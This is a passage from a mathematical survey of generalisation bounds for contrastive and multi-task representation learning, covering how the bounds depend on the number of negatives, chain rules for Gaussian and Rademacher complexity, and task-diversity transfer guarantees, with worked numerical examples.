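The margin v_m is positive when h(x) has a larger inner product with the similar input than with the m-th negative. In the rest of this section, unless stated otherwise, all representation vectors have length at most 1, so every margin lies between −2 and 2. With k = 9, the loss is 2.30 when all the margins are 0 and 0.80 when they are all 2. The hinge version is the larger of 0 and 1 − v, where v is the smallest margin. When the margins change, each loss changes by at most the largest change in any single margin.

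Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, gave the framework that later bounds build on. They assume that the n tuples are independent, and that within each tuple x and x⁺ are independent draws from one hidden class and each negative comes from a class drawn at random.

Their framework also connects the contrastive loss to classification. The mean classifier compares h(x) with the average representation of each class. With one negative and a loss scaled to 1 at zero margin, its average loss on two-class tasks is at most

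$$\frac{L_{\mathrm{un}}(h)-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

where L_un is the expected contrastive loss and τ is the probability that the negative comes from the same class as x. The proof uses Jensen's inequality: since the loss is convex, replacing x⁺ and x⁻ by their class averages can only lower its mean. A bound on the generalisation gap of the contrastive loss therefore gives a bound on classification error as well.

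In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the mean classifier averaged 92.0% accuracy on two-class tasks with contrastive features and 95.9% with features from supervised training. On sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles, both kinds of features gave 97.7%. The experiments drew similar pairs from the known classes, which matches the theory more closely than most practical training does.

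More negatives do not always help. With 100 equally common classes and k = 100 negatives, at least one negative shares the class of x in 63% of tuples, and minimising the loss then pushes apart inputs from the same class. Arora and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving beyond some number of negatives. This problem comes from the training objective, so it would remain with unlimited data and is separate from how the generalisation gap depends on k.

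### From a power of k to a logarithm

The input x appears in all k margins, so if h(x) moves by a small distance ε, each margin can move by up to 2ε, and the vector of margins by up to 2ε√k in Euclidean distance. A Euclidean contraction argument that removes the loss and the margins separately therefore has a Lipschitz constant of order √k. Up to constants and the confidence term, the bound of Arora and colleagues is √k times the vector-valued Rademacher complexity of H on all k + 2 inputs of every tuple.

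Papers describe this result's dependence on k differently. Some mention only the explicit √k. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning*, count the dependence as linear, because the complexity itself typically grows as √(kr/n), which contributes another factor of √k. For a well-known image method with 65,536 negatives, they calculate that the earlier bound therefore needs n to be at least k²r, or 4.3 billion times the number of features.

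Their first improvement applies Maurer's inequality twice. The first application removes the loss and gives each margin its own sign, and the second removes the inner products. Each margin involves only three representation vectors, so its Lipschitz constant is at most √6 for every k. The explicit √k disappears, and the bound is typically of order √(kr/n).

To remove the other √k, Lei and colleagues use the fact that the loss is Lipschitz in the maximum norm. They expand the n tuples into nk triples, each with x, x⁺ and one negative. A finite list that approximates the margins to within ε on all nk triples also approximates the losses to within ε on all n tuples. The covering number of the losses is thus at most that of the margins on the larger sample. Let R*_nk be the largest Rademacher complexity of the margins on any nk of these triples, with repetition allowed. Then the empirical complexity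 of the losses is at most

$$\frac{48}{\sqrt n}+48\sqrt k\;R^*_{nk}\Bigl(1+\ln(4n^{3/2}k)\,\bigl\lceil\log_2(\sqrt n/12)\bigr\rceil\Bigr).$$

R*_nk is a complexity on nk points and typically falls as 1/√(nk). This cancels the factor √k, leaving k only inside a logarithm.

Suppose R*_nk = 1/√(nk) and n is one million. Raising k from 1 to 65,536 increases the complexity bound from 7.5 to 11.2, so the dependence on k is now mild, but the constants are still large. The bound on the gap is twice the complexity bound, or about 22 at k = 65,536, while the hinge loss never exceeds 3. At that k, the gap bound falls below 3 only with about 210 million tuples. The result explains why many negatives need not make the gap large, but it doesn't give a useful guarantee on the loss of a model trained on a million tuples.

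These logarithms arise because the proof uses covering numbers and the fat-shattering dimension. They don't come from normal variables, since the proof uses random signs throughout, so changing the noise would not remove them. A Gaussian comparison would not help either, because it measures Euclidean distances and cannot use the stronger condition on the loss. Lei and colleagues leave open whether the logarithm of k is necessary.

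Using the vector-valued complexity also reduces the bound by a factor of √r compared with bounding each coordinate separately. For linear features h(x) = Ux, suppose that the squared entries of the matrix U sum to at most 1 and the inputs have length at most 1. The vector-valued complexity is then at most √(r/n), because the limit on U applies to all its rows together. Bounding each coordinate separately allows the squared entries of every row to sum to 1, which gives r/√n. For r = 512, this second bound is about 23 times larger.

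For the logistic loss, Lei and colleagues obtain a faster rate when the training loss is near zero, because the loss changes slowly where it is small. The difference between two loss values is at most the largest change in a margin multiplied by twice the square root of the larger loss. With zero training loss, the gap falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors and for typical complexities.

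### Deep networks

Lei and colleagues peel off the network's layers one at a time, which leaves a product of the weight matrices' Frobenius norms (each the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). In *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning*, Nong, Ledent and colleagues (2024) cover the network's outputs directly. They put every input from every tuple into one auxiliary dataset and approximate the representation uniformly on all of it. The covering number they use grows only slowly with the size of this dataset, so k again enters through a logarithm. They then bound the empirical Rademacher complexity of the losses from this covering number, without vector contraction or the fat-shattering dimension.

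The tuples are still independent, but negatives now come only from classes other than x's, and representation vectors may be longer than 1. The basic bound falls as 1/√n and contains the square of the product of the layers' spectral norms. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product is squared because each margin multiplies two outputs of the same network, so an error in the weights affects both factors. With ten layers of spectral norm 2, the product is 1,024 and its square is over a million.

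A second bound replaces one of the two products by a limit b on the length of the representation vectors. Nong and colleagues modify the loss so that it equals the original when all the vectors in a tuple are shorter than b and rises to its maximum when any of them exceeds 2b. The modified loss is never smaller than the original, so any bound on it also bounds the original. This adds a term to the bound equal to the fraction of training tuples that contain a vector longer than b. A third bound uses the measured sizes of the hidden layers in the same way, and a fourth counts parameters instead of norms. These bounds still contain logarithms of k, n, the network's width and its norms, in different combinations.

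### Reusing the same labelled inputs

All of these bounds assume independent tuples. When labels are available, engineers usually build many tuples from a fixed collection, so the same data point appears in many of them. Swapping one point during symmetrisation then changes many tuples at once, and the standard proof does not apply.

In *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings*, Nong and Ledent (2025) start from N independent labelled inputs. For each class, they average the loss over every valid tuple, with x and x⁺ from that class and k negatives from other classes. They then weight these averages by the observed class frequencies. With k = 5, 1,000 inputs in ten equal classes give nearly 5 × 10¹⁷ tuples.

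Averages of this kind are called U-statistics. An old method restores independence by shuffling the inputs, cutting them into disjoint tuples and averaging the loss over those tuples. Averaging the result over all shuffles gives the average over all valid tuples, so by Jensen's inequality, a bound for one set of disjoint tuples carries over to the full average. The relevant complexity is therefore the empirical Rademacher complexity of the losses on disjoint tuples, even though training uses overlapping ones.

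The excess loss of the trained model over the best in the class falls as 1/√Ñ, where

$$\tilde N=N\,\min\Bigl\{\frac{\rho_{\min}}2,\;\frac{1-\rho_{\max}}k\Bigr\}$$

and ρ_min and ρ_max are the probabilities of the rarest and the most common class. For N = 50,000 and 100 equally common classes, Ñ is 250 for every k up to 198 and about 50 for k = 1,000. If the rarest class has a probability of 0.001, Ñ is at most 25. The confidence term contains the logarithm of the number of classes, because the proof controls each class separately.

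The dependence on k is consistent with the earlier results, which are stated in terms of the number of tuples, n. Because n disjoint tuples use N ≈ nk inputs, a rate of 1/√n in tuples is about √(k/N) in inputs.

Training on M tuples sampled from the full set adds terms of order 1/√M to the bound. Sampling more tuples shrinks these terms without collecting more data. In a test on handwritten digits, Nong and Ledent recombined the inputs from 100 disjoint tuples. A two-layer network trained on enough recombined tuples beat one trained on the original 100 and came close to one trained on every valid tuple.

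### Very many classes

A requirement that grows as 1/ρ_min is too strict when most classes are rare, because a rare class contributes little to the overall loss, so it does not need an accurate estimate of its own. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* uses this to improve the analysis of the same estimator. With C classes, the number of inputs needed grows as the larger of C and k, regardless of the class probabilities, provided none exceeds ½ and N is at least of order k², up to logarithms.

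The paper also introduces a second estimator, which treats all the classes together. It estimates two losses, one with negatives from any class and the other with one negative forced to share the class of x, then combines them to correct for collisions. The required number of inputs grows as k/(1 − τ)², where τ is now the probability that at least one of k unrestricted negatives shares the class of x.

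The next table compares all the results by how fast the number of inputs needed to reach a fixed error grows. It counts k + 2 inputs for each independent tuple and assumes the typical complexities described above.

| Result | Complexity in the bound | Inputs needed | Remaining logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Vector-valued Rademacher | k³ | None from the complexity |
| Lei and colleagues, Euclidean | Vector-valued Rademacher, with separate signs for each negative | k² | None from the complexity |
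| Lei and colleagues, maximum norm | Worst-case Rademacher on nk triples | k | ln(nk) times ln n in the error |
| Nong and colleagues | Empirical Rademacher of the losses, through covering numbers | k | k, n, width and norms |
| Nong and Ledent | Empirical Rademacher of the losses on disjoint tuples | 1/ρ_min or k/(1 − ρ_max), whichever is larger | Number of classes, and others from the function class |
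| *A Refined Generalization Analysis*, first estimator | Worst-case entropy integral, computed from covering numbers | C or k, whichever is larger | Number of classes, and others from the function class |
| *A Refined Generalization Analysis*, second estimator | Worst-case entropy integral | k/(1 − τ)² | Several, including the function class |

For the logistic loss, the confidence term in every row also contains a logarithm of k, because the largest possible loss grows as ln k.

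The frequency of collisions determines which of the last two estimators has the better guarantee. With 10,000 equally common classes and k = 100, τ is about 0.01, and the requirement is 10,000 for the first estimator and about 102 for the second. With 100 classes and k = 200, τ is 0.87, and the requirement is 200 for the first and about 11,000 for the second. These figures omit constants and logarithms, but the differences are large enough to show where each method is useful.

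## Chain rules when representation and predictor are learned together

Contraction bounds the complexity of a class of representations after one fixed function has acted on it. Training, however, picks the predictor f from a class F after seeing the data, so the outer function is not fixed. If F is finite, a union bound solves the problem. Write F∘H for the class of all models f(h(x)), and suppose that every f is L-Lipschitz with values between −1 and 1. Then

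$$\hat G_S(F\circ H)\;\le\; L\,\hat G_S(H)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln|F|}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 predictors and n = 10,000, the choice of predictor adds only 0.037. But there are infinitely many linear predictors, so for them the second term is infinite. A chain rule replaces that term with a measure of F that can stay finite.

### Maurer's chain rule

A rule of this kind for normal variables comes from Maurer (2014), in *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes*. Let Y be the output set of H on the sample. Each member y of Y consists of n representation vectors y_1, …, y_n with r coordinates each, and F(Y) is the set of all vectors (f(y_1), …, f(y_n)). As before, G without a hat omits the factor 1/n. For any fixed member y⁰ of Y,

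$$G(F(Y))\;\le\; C_1\,L\,G(Y)\;+\;C_2\,D(Y)\,Q(F)\;+\;G(F(y^0)),$$

where C_1 and C_2 are universal constants.

The first term is the cost of learning the representation. It depends on the predictors only through L, the largest Lipschitz constant in F. The second term contains the diameter D(Y), which is the largest distance between two members of Y, and a Gaussian average of difference quotients:

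$$Q(F)=\sup_{y\ne y'}\;\frac{1}{\|y-y'\|}\;\mathbb{E}_g\sup_{f\in F}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\bigl(f(y_i)-f(y'_i)\bigr).$$

Q(F) measures how well changes in the predictors' outputs can match noise when one representation replaces another. The last term is the complexity of F on a single representation, as if h were fixed in advance.

For linear predictors w·h(x) with ‖w‖ ≤ 5, both L and Q(F) are at most 5. If the representation vectors have length at most 1 and n = 10,000, then D(Y) is at most 200. Dividing by n gives

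$$\hat G_S(F\circ H)\;\le\;5\,C_1\,\hat G_S(H)+0.1\,C_2+0.05.$$

The final 0.05 is the complexity of the linear class on a fixed representation, so learning h on the same data adds the other two terms.

The rule is tight up to constants in two extreme cases. If H contains a single map, G(Y) and D(Y) are zero and the last term equals the complexity exactly. If F contains a single function, the last two terms are zero and the first is the contraction inequality with an extra factor C_1.

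Between these extremes, the rule's bound can be far too large. Suppose h(x) = Ux has 512 coordinates, the squared entries of U sum to at most 1, and the inputs have length 1. Then Ĝ_S(H) is about 0.23 and the first term is 1.13·C_1, where C_1 is at least 1. But w·Ux is a linear function of x with weights of length at most 5, so the true complexity is at most 0.05. The bound is more than 20 times too large here because its first term does not account for the predictors being linear.

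Maurer finds the same dependence on dimension in a two-layer kernel machine, where each layer applies a Gaussian kernel to its input and then a linear map of bounded norm. The bound on the generalisation gap grows as √(r/n), where r is the number of first-layer outputs. Maurer concludes that the result suits only intermediate representations of rather low dimension.

Q(F) has many of the same properties as Gaussian complexity. It does not change when F expands to include all weighted averages of its members, and for a sum of two classes it is at most the sum of their values. For a finite class it is at most L√(2 ln|F|). But Maurer found no counterpart of contraction for it, so each new type of predictor may need its own calculation.

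### Why the constants are large

For each y in Y, the proof defines X_y = sup_f Σg_i f(y_i), the best match to the Gaussian variables g_i that any predictor can achieve at y. The complexity of the composite class is the mean of the largest X_y. Because X_y is itself a supremum, it is not normally distributed, so the Gaussian comparison theorems do not apply to it.

Two members y and y′ satisfy

$$X_y-X_{y'}\;\le\;\sup_{f\in F}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\bigl(f(y_i)-f(y'_i)\bigr).$$

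The right side has mean at most Q(F)·‖y − y′‖. It is also Lipschitz in the normal variables with constant at most L‖y − y′‖, so by Gaussian concentration it exceeds its mean by s with probability at most exp(−s²/(2L²‖y − y′‖²)). The differences X_y − X_y′ therefore have tails like those of a Gaussian process on Y scaled by L, except for a shift of at most Q(F)·‖y − y′‖.

Chaining then bounds the largest X_y. The tails contribute L times a sum over scales, and the shifts contribute a multiple of D(Y)·Q(F). Maurer turns the sum over scales back into G(Y) using Talagrand's theorem that the best such sum is at most a constant times the Gaussian complexity. The constants from the chaining step and Talagrand's theorem multiply. Maurer calls the result preliminary for this reason and gives no numerical values.

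The rule also applies to several layers, with the output set of each layer serving as Y for the next. Each further layer then multiplies the bottom layer's complexity by its own Lipschitz constant and another factor of C_1. Some bounds that use the ranks of a network's weight matrices start from this iterated form.

### Many tasks with one representation

Maurer and colleagues apply the chain rule to t tasks that share a representation h and have separate predictors f_1, …, f_t. Each task has n examples, so h is learned from all nt examples and each predictor from only n.

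The second term of the chain rule reflects this difference. For t separate predictors, the average of difference quotients is at most √t·Q(F), because the tasks' contributions add up and Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the sum of the distances within tasks. The diameter grows as √(nt), and averaging the loss gives a factor of 1/(nt). The product of these three factors is of order 1/√n, which does not depend on t.

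Their first theorem concerns the tasks used in training. It assumes a loss between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant 1. To simplify the statement, it also assumes that H contains the zero map and that f(0) = 0 for every predictor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average expected loss of the trained models exceeds the lowest average that H and F allow by at most

$$c_1L\,\hat G_S(H)+\frac{c_2\,Q(F)\,\rho}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{nt}}.$$

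Here ρ is the largest root mean square of ‖h(x)‖ over the nt inputs for any h in H. For many classes Ĝ_S(H) falls as 1/√(nt), so adding tasks reduces the representation term even when each task has few examples. The predictor term falls only with the number of examples per task, but it can still be small if the representations are selective. For example, if every h(x) has length 1 on at most 1% of the inputs and 0 on the rest, ρ is at most 0.1, and the predictor term is at most a tenth of what it would be if every h(x) had length 1.

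The second theorem concerns how well the learned representation serves a new task with n examples of its own. It assumes that the new task and the training tasks are independent draws from an "environment", a probability distribution over tasks. The representation term now falls only as 1/√t, where t is the number of training tasks, however large n is. The confidence term is √(8 ln(4/δ)/t), which is 0.59 for 100 tasks at the 95% level and above 1 for ten tasks. A million examples of one task give little information about which features other tasks need, and the theorem assumes no connection between tasks beyond their common environment.

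### A rule with explicit constants

Tripuraneni and colleagues proved a chain rule that avoids Q(F) and has explicit constants. For t tasks with n examples each,

$$\hat G_S(F^t\circ H)\;\le\;\frac{4d}{(nt)^2}+128\,\ln(nt)\,\Bigl[L\,\hat G_S(H)+\max_Z\,\hat G_Z(F)\Bigr],$$

where F^t∘H contains every choice of one representation and t predictors, and d is the largest root-mean-square difference between the outputs of two such choices on the sample. Z ranges over the sets of n representation vectors that some h in H produces on one task's inputs. The bracket contains only ordinary Gaussian complexities, and textbooks have bounds on these for many classes.

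The proof uses covering numbers. Let N(u) be the number of balls of radius u, measured in root-mean-square distance, needed to cover the output set of the composite class.

1. Dudley's entropy integral bounds the complexity by 4δ plus 32/√(nt) times the integral of √(ln N(u)) from δ to d, for any δ between 0 and d.
2. A product cover separates the two classes. Cover the outputs of H with balls of radius u/(2L), and for each centre h′ cover the outputs of F on the vectors h′(x) with balls of radius u/2. Replacing h by a nearby h′ changes the output of f by at most u/2, and replacing f by a nearby f′ changes it by at most another u/2. The logarithm of the number of pairs is the sum of the logarithms for the two classes, with the one for F counted t times.
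3. Sudakov's lower bound for Gaussian processes turns covering numbers back into complexities. For H it states that ln N(u) is at most 4nt·Ĝ_S(H)²/u², and a similar bound holds for F.

After the third step, the integrand is proportional to 1/u, so its integral is proportional to ln(d/δ). Setting δ = d/(nt)² makes ln(d/δ) equal to 2 ln(nt), which is the source of the logarithm.

The printed proof omits a factor of 2 when halving the radii, so its steps give 256 instead of 128. The theorem still holds, because a sharper standard form of the entropy integral has the constant 10 instead of 32 and gives about 80 ln(nt).

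For a million examples, 128 ln(nt) is about 1,770. Under Sudakov's bound, every scale u can contribute the full Gaussian complexity, and there are about 40 halvings between d and d/(nt)². Maurer's proof has no logarithm because Talagrand's theorem bounds the contributions of all scales together.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also give a version without the sample size. If C is the expression in brackets and is at most d, the complexity is at most 64C(1 + ln(d/C)). With outputs between −1 and 1, d is at most 2, and C = 0.01 gives a bound of 4.0. The Gaussian complexity of such functions never exceeds 0.80, so the bound is uninformative until C falls to about 0.0015. These rules are useful for finding how an error bound scales with n, t and the size of each class, but they are too loose to certify a particular model unless the sample is enormous.

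### Task diversity and transfer to a new task

To improve on the 1/√t rate for new tasks, Tripuraneni and colleagues replace the random environment with assumptions about how the tasks relate. They assume that all tasks have the same input distribution and share a true representation h* in H. In task j, the label depends on x only through f_j*(h*(x)), with f_j* in F. The learner fits one representation to the t training tasks, freezes it, and fits a new predictor on m examples of the new task.

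Even under these assumptions, transfer can fail. Suppose h* has two features and every training task uses only the first. A representation that gets only the second feature completely wrong then has the same training loss as h*, but no predictor built on it can succeed at a new task that depends on the second feature.

The definition of task diversity rules this out. For any candidate h′ in H, let A(h′) be the extra expected loss from using h′ in place of h*, averaged over the training tasks, with the best predictor for h′ in each task. Let M(h′) be the largest such extra loss over all the new tasks under consideration. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if

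$$M(h')\;\le\;\frac{A(h')}{\nu}+\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } h'\in H.$$

A small loss on the training tasks then guarantees a small loss on every new task, and a small ν makes the guarantee weak.

Tripuraneni and colleagues calculate ν for linear predictors with squared loss. If task j has weight vector α_j, and the new task's weights have length at most 1, then ε = 0 and ν is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of the matrices α_jα_jᵀ. This eigenvalue is zero unless the α_j span all r dimensions, which requires at least r tasks. If every α_j has length 1, the r eigenvalues sum to 1, so ν is at most 1/r and the factor 1/ν is at least r, which is 512 for a representation with 512 features.

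The resulting theorem bounds the excess loss on the new task by a constant times

$$\frac{\ell\,\ln(nt)}{\nu}\Bigl[L\,G_{nt}(H)+\bar G_n(F)\Bigr]+\ell\,\bar G_m(F),$$

plus ε and smaller terms. ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, G_nt(H) is the expected Gaussian complexity of H on nt examples, and the bars mark the largest complexity of F on any n or m representation vectors that H can produce. The table compares how the terms shrink in the three guarantees when the complexities have their typical rates.

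| Guarantee | Cost of the representation | Cost of the predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Maurer and colleagues, training tasks | 1/√(nt) | 1/√n |
| Maurer and colleagues, new task from the environment | 1/√t | 1/√n |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues, new task after diverse training tasks | ln(nt)/(ν√(nt)) | ln(nt)/(ν√n) + 1/√m |

In a logistic-regression example, the representation projects d input coordinates onto r features. Without constants and logarithms, the bound for transfer is (1/ν)(√(dr²/(nt)) + √(r/n)) + √(r/m), and the bound for learning from scratch is √(d/m). Take d = 1,000, r = 5, t = 100 training tasks with n = 100,000 examples each, m = 500, and ν = 0.2, the best possible value for weight vectors of length 1. The transfer bound is then 0.29 + 0.10 = 0.39, and the bound from scratch is 1.41. But restoring only the factor ln(nt), which is 16 here, raises the 0.29 to 4.6 and makes the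 transfer bound the larger one. The advantage of transfer is certain only in the limit of abundant training data.

The explicit constant is larger still. The training-phase theorem multiplies the bracket by 4,096·ℓ·ln(nt). Even if the bracket were only 1/√(nt) and ℓ were 1, the bound would need about nine billion examples to fall below 1.

Diversity can also hold when the predictors are not linear. In another example, the representation is a single number and each predictor is an increasing function of it. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that ν is then at least 1/t for any new predictor that is a weighted average of the training ones, and that a new predictor within ε of such an average adds at most ε. The theory doesn't cover fine-tuning, where training on the new task also changes the representation.

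### Where the logarithms come from in a deep network

Tripuraneni and colleagues apply the theorem to a representation computed by a deep network with tanh activations, followed by a linear predictor for each task. They omit the logarithms from their final statement, but in three places in the proof, the choice of noise or the chain rule loosens the bound.

| Step | Factor | At nt = 1,000,000 | Would random signs remove it? |
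|---|---|---|---|
| From random signs to normal variables, after symmetrisation | √(π/2) | 1.25 | Yes |
| Chain rule | 128 ln(nt) | 1,770 | No |
| From a Rademacher bound for the network back to Gaussian complexity | ln(nt) | 13.8 | Yes |

The last conversion is needed because the chain rule uses the Gaussian complexity of H, while the norm bound taken from the literature on networks is for Rademacher complexity. The paper handles the r coordinates of the representation one at a time and multiplies the Rademacher bound for each by ln(nt). The representation term therefore contains ln(nt) squared, which is 191 for a million examples. Just before this step, the paper quotes a better inequality with the factor 2√(ln(nt)), which is 7.4 for a million examples. The still sharper factor √(2 ln(2nt)) is 5.4. Either factor would have reduced the power of ln(nt) in the representation term from 2 to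 3/2.

The proof of the chain rule does not allow random signs to replace normal variables throughout, because Sudakov's lower bound fails for random signs. For example, covering the n bumps on single training points takes n Euclidean balls of radius ½, but their Rademacher complexity (without the factor 1/n) stays at 1 however large n is. If the replacement were possible, the first and third factors would disappear and the representation term would be about 17 times smaller.

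Bounding the Gaussian complexity of the network directly is a simpler way to avoid the third factor. The proof of the network bound removes the layers by contraction and then uses the tails of weighted sums of the inputs, and both steps also work with normal variables. Once we fix the magnitudes |g_i|, only the signs remain random, and contraction applies with the activation φ(u) replaced by |g_i|·φ(u/|g_i|), which has the same Lipschitz constant. The Gaussian bound therefore has the same form as the Rademacher one, with no additional logarithm. The second factor of ln(nt) comes only from reusing a published bound.

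The logarithm in the chain rule comes from summing over scales. Maurer's rule avoids it while still using Gaussian variables, but its bound has unknown constants and includes the quantity Q(F).

### The chain rule with random signs

Chu and Raginsky (2023), in *A Chain Rule for the Expected Suprema of Bernoulli Processes*, proved a counterpart of Maurer's rule for Rademacher complexity. (A Bernoulli process is a family of sums weighted with random signs.) Let F be a countable class of real-valued functions on r-dimensional space, all L-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, and let Y be a countable output set. Write R for Rademacher complexity without the factor 1/n, and assume that R(Y) and R(F(Y)) are finite. Then there is an auxiliary set S, whose members also consist of n vectors with r coordinates, such that for every τ in S

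$$R(F(Y))\;\le\;C\,\bigl[\,L\,R(Y)+D(S)\,Q_{\pm}(F,S)+R(F(\tau))\,\bigr].$$

C is a universal constant, and Q_±(F, S) is Maurer's average of difference quotients, with random signs replacing the normal variables and pairs taken from S. All three terms use random signs. Normal variables appear only in the bound on the Gaussian complexity of S, which is at most a constant times R(Y). The printed theorem omits that constant, but the proof requires it. No coordinate in S is larger in magnitude than the largest coordinate in Y.

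The auxiliary set S consists of the vectors v from the Bednorz–Latała theorem, which splits each y in Y into u + v so that the ℓ1 norms of the u and the Gaussian complexity of the v are both at most a constant times R(Y). Chu and Raginsky first replace f(y_i) by f(v_i) at every sample point. For any choice of signs, this changes the sum by at most LΣ‖u_i‖, and the ℓ1 norm of u bounds Σ‖u_i‖. They then follow Maurer's proof on S, using McDiarmid's inequality to get concentration for random signs. Chaining gives L·G(S), which is at most a constant times L·R(Y).

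A Lipschitz condition in Euclidean distance is enough here because each f acts on one sample point at a time and returns one number. Maurer's rule also covers functions that take all the representation vectors at once and return a vector. For that case, Chu and Raginsky also require the functions to be Lipschitz in the ℓ1 norm, because the set of the u is small only in that norm.

Applying Maurer's rule and then converting G(Y) into R(Y) would introduce a factor of up to √(2 ln(2rn)), which the new rule avoids. Ignoring constants, this makes the first term four times smaller for the bumps with n = 10,000 but barely changes it for a Euclidean ball. The constants are unknown because they include those of the Bednorz–Latała theorem and of chaining. In the deep-network example, the new rule would let us use the network's Rademacher bound directly and would remove both logarithms, but it is unknown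 whether the result would be smaller than 1,770 times the complexity.

The set S has a practical drawback, since it may contain vectors that no representation in H produces. If the vectors in Y have length at most 1, a vector in S can be as long as √r, which is about 22.6 for r = 512 features. The predictors' difference quotients must be bounded on this larger region. Linear predictors meet this condition because their difference quotients have the same bound everywhere.

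For the class of all bounded L-Lipschitz predictors, Chu and Raginsky replace the last two terms with an explicit rate. If the representation vectors lie in a ball of radius B, the predictors add a multiple of LB to the normalised complexity. The multiplier falls as 1/√n for one feature, as ln n/√n for two, and as n^(−1/r) for r > 2 features, with a constant that depends on r. For 512 features and a million examples, n^(−1/r) is 0.97, and halving it would take 2⁵¹² times as many examples. With either Rademacher or Gaussian noise, this kind of bound is therefore too loose to be useful when the predictor can be any smooth function of a high-dimensional representation. The predictor has to be restricted further, for example to linear functions or a ball of kernel functions.

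The one-feature case removes a logarithmic factor from a bound that Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir used as an intermediate step in their bound for deep networks. For real-valued functions with values between −B and B, composed with arbitrary L-Lipschitz functions, the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times L(B/√n + R̂_S), where R̂_S is the complexity of the inner class. The earlier bound multiplied R̂_S by ln^(3/2) n, which is about 51 for a million examples.

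### Faster rates when the best loss is small

The bounds so far fall at best as one over the square root of the number of examples. Learning can be much faster when the best model in the class has a loss near zero. Watkins, Ullah and colleagues extend the task-diversity framework to this case in *Optimistic Rates for Multi-Task Representation Learning*. They assume that the loss is non-negative, bounded and smooth (its slope changes at a limited rate), as the squared loss is on a bounded range.

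Their method measures local complexity, which counts only models whose loss on the sample is at most r. (In this subsection r is a level of loss.) The complexity shrinks as r does, and the analysis looks for the fixed point r̄ at which an upper bound on the local complexity equals r itself. For a single task with losses up to 1, the excess loss is then at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\lambda\,\bar r}+\bar r,$$

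apart from the confidence terms, where λ is the lowest expected loss in the class. With r̄ = 0.01, this is 0.06 for λ = 0.25 and 0.01 for λ = 0. The usual square-root rate would give 0.1 in both cases. For transfer, one such expression covers the new task, and another, divided by ν, covers the training tasks. A noiseless new task can therefore have a fast rate in m even when the training tasks are noisy.

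The proof controls the smooth loss with Gaussian complexities, the entropy integral and Sudakov's bound, which adds a factor of ln(nt). It then applies the chain rule of Tripuraneni and colleagues, which adds another. Taking the fixed point squares both factors, so for the training tasks r̄ contains the fourth power of ln(nt), about 36,400 for a million examples. If λ = 0 and the complexity of the classes behaves like √(1,000/(nt)), then, ignoring constants, the fast rate with its four logarithms gives a smaller bound than the slow rate with one only after about 350 billion training examples.

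For Lipschitz losses that need not be smooth, Watkins and colleagues give a local chain rule. It keeps a representation only if some choice of predictors makes its loss at most r, and it keeps predictors only if some representation does the same for them. Let ψ_H(r) and ψ_F(r) be bounds on the worst-case Gaussian complexities of the two restricted classes. The local complexity of the composite losses is then at most a constant times

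$$\bigl(L\,\ell\,\psi_F(r)+\psi_H(r)\bigr)\ln(nt)+\frac{d}{(nt)^2},$$

with ℓ again the Lipschitz constant of the loss and d now a bound on the outputs. This is the printed form, and the Lipschitz constants are on the wrong term. To see this, let F contain a single function, so that ψ_F is zero. Shrink every representation by a factor of 1,000 and let f enlarge its input by the same factor. The models have not changed, but the main term of the bound is 1,000 times smaller, and we could repeat the trick without limit. With L·ℓ in front of ψ_H instead, the two changes cancel, as they do in the global rule.

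The title of that result refers to local Rademacher complexity, but the rule uses Gaussian complexities and still includes the factor ln(nt). Restricting to small losses also helps only when few representations admit a good predictor. If F is flexible enough to give almost every h in H a low loss on the sample, ψ_H(r) is hardly smaller than the complexity of all of H.

### Random signs in a transfer bound for imitation learning

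Chan, Pereida and Bergstra (2023), in *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning*, state a transfer bound directly in Rademacher complexity. Their agent learns to imitate an expert's demonstrations by behavioural cloning, which treats the expert's action in each state as a label to predict. It learns a shared representation from t source tasks with n state-action pairs each, freezes it, and fits a task-specific map on m pairs from the target task.

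Their measure of diversity is a number σ > 0, with larger values for more diverse tasks. For a deterministic expert, and under further assumptions, the value that the agent loses relative to the expert is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\rm gen}+2\zeta}.$$

Here γ is the discount factor for future rewards, ζ measures how far the expert's policy lies outside the class, and ε_gen has terms of order 1/(σ√(nt)), 1/√m and the Rademacher complexity of H divided by σ. The leading factor is very large for long tasks. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, but the bound is below 100 only if ε_gen + 2ζ is less than 0.0000125.

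Chan and colleagues describe their bound as tighter than earlier Gaussian ones by a factor of order ln(nt), citing the comparison lemma of Bartlett and Mendelson. That factor is only a loose upper limit on the difference. Their form is convenient, though, because published Rademacher bounds for networks can be used in it without the conversion that added a logarithmic factor to the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues.

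They also tested transfer in four simulated environments: a frozen lake, a pendulum, a cheetah and a walker. More source tasks and more data per source task generally improved the agent. It beat an agent trained only on the same target data in the two harder environments, cheetah and walker, and performed about equally well in the other two. Adding target data helped only slightly once the representation had been learned. This fits a bound in which learning the representation requires most of the data, but the experiments varied only the amounts of data and would look the same under a Gaussian version of the theorem.

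## How norms, rank and depth of a network enter the bounds

The chain rules express the cost of learning a representation through the complexity of H. When H is a class of deep networks, a bound on that complexity becomes a formula in the sizes of the weights. The networks in this section have D weight matrices W_1, …, W_D and compute

$$f(x) = W_D\,\sigma(W_{D-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x)\cdots)),$$

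where σ acts on each coordinate separately. Unless stated otherwise, σ is the ReLU function max(0, z), there are no bias terms, and the output is a single number. A linear predictor is then simply the last matrix, so a bound for the whole network covers the choice of representation and predictor together, without a chain rule.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

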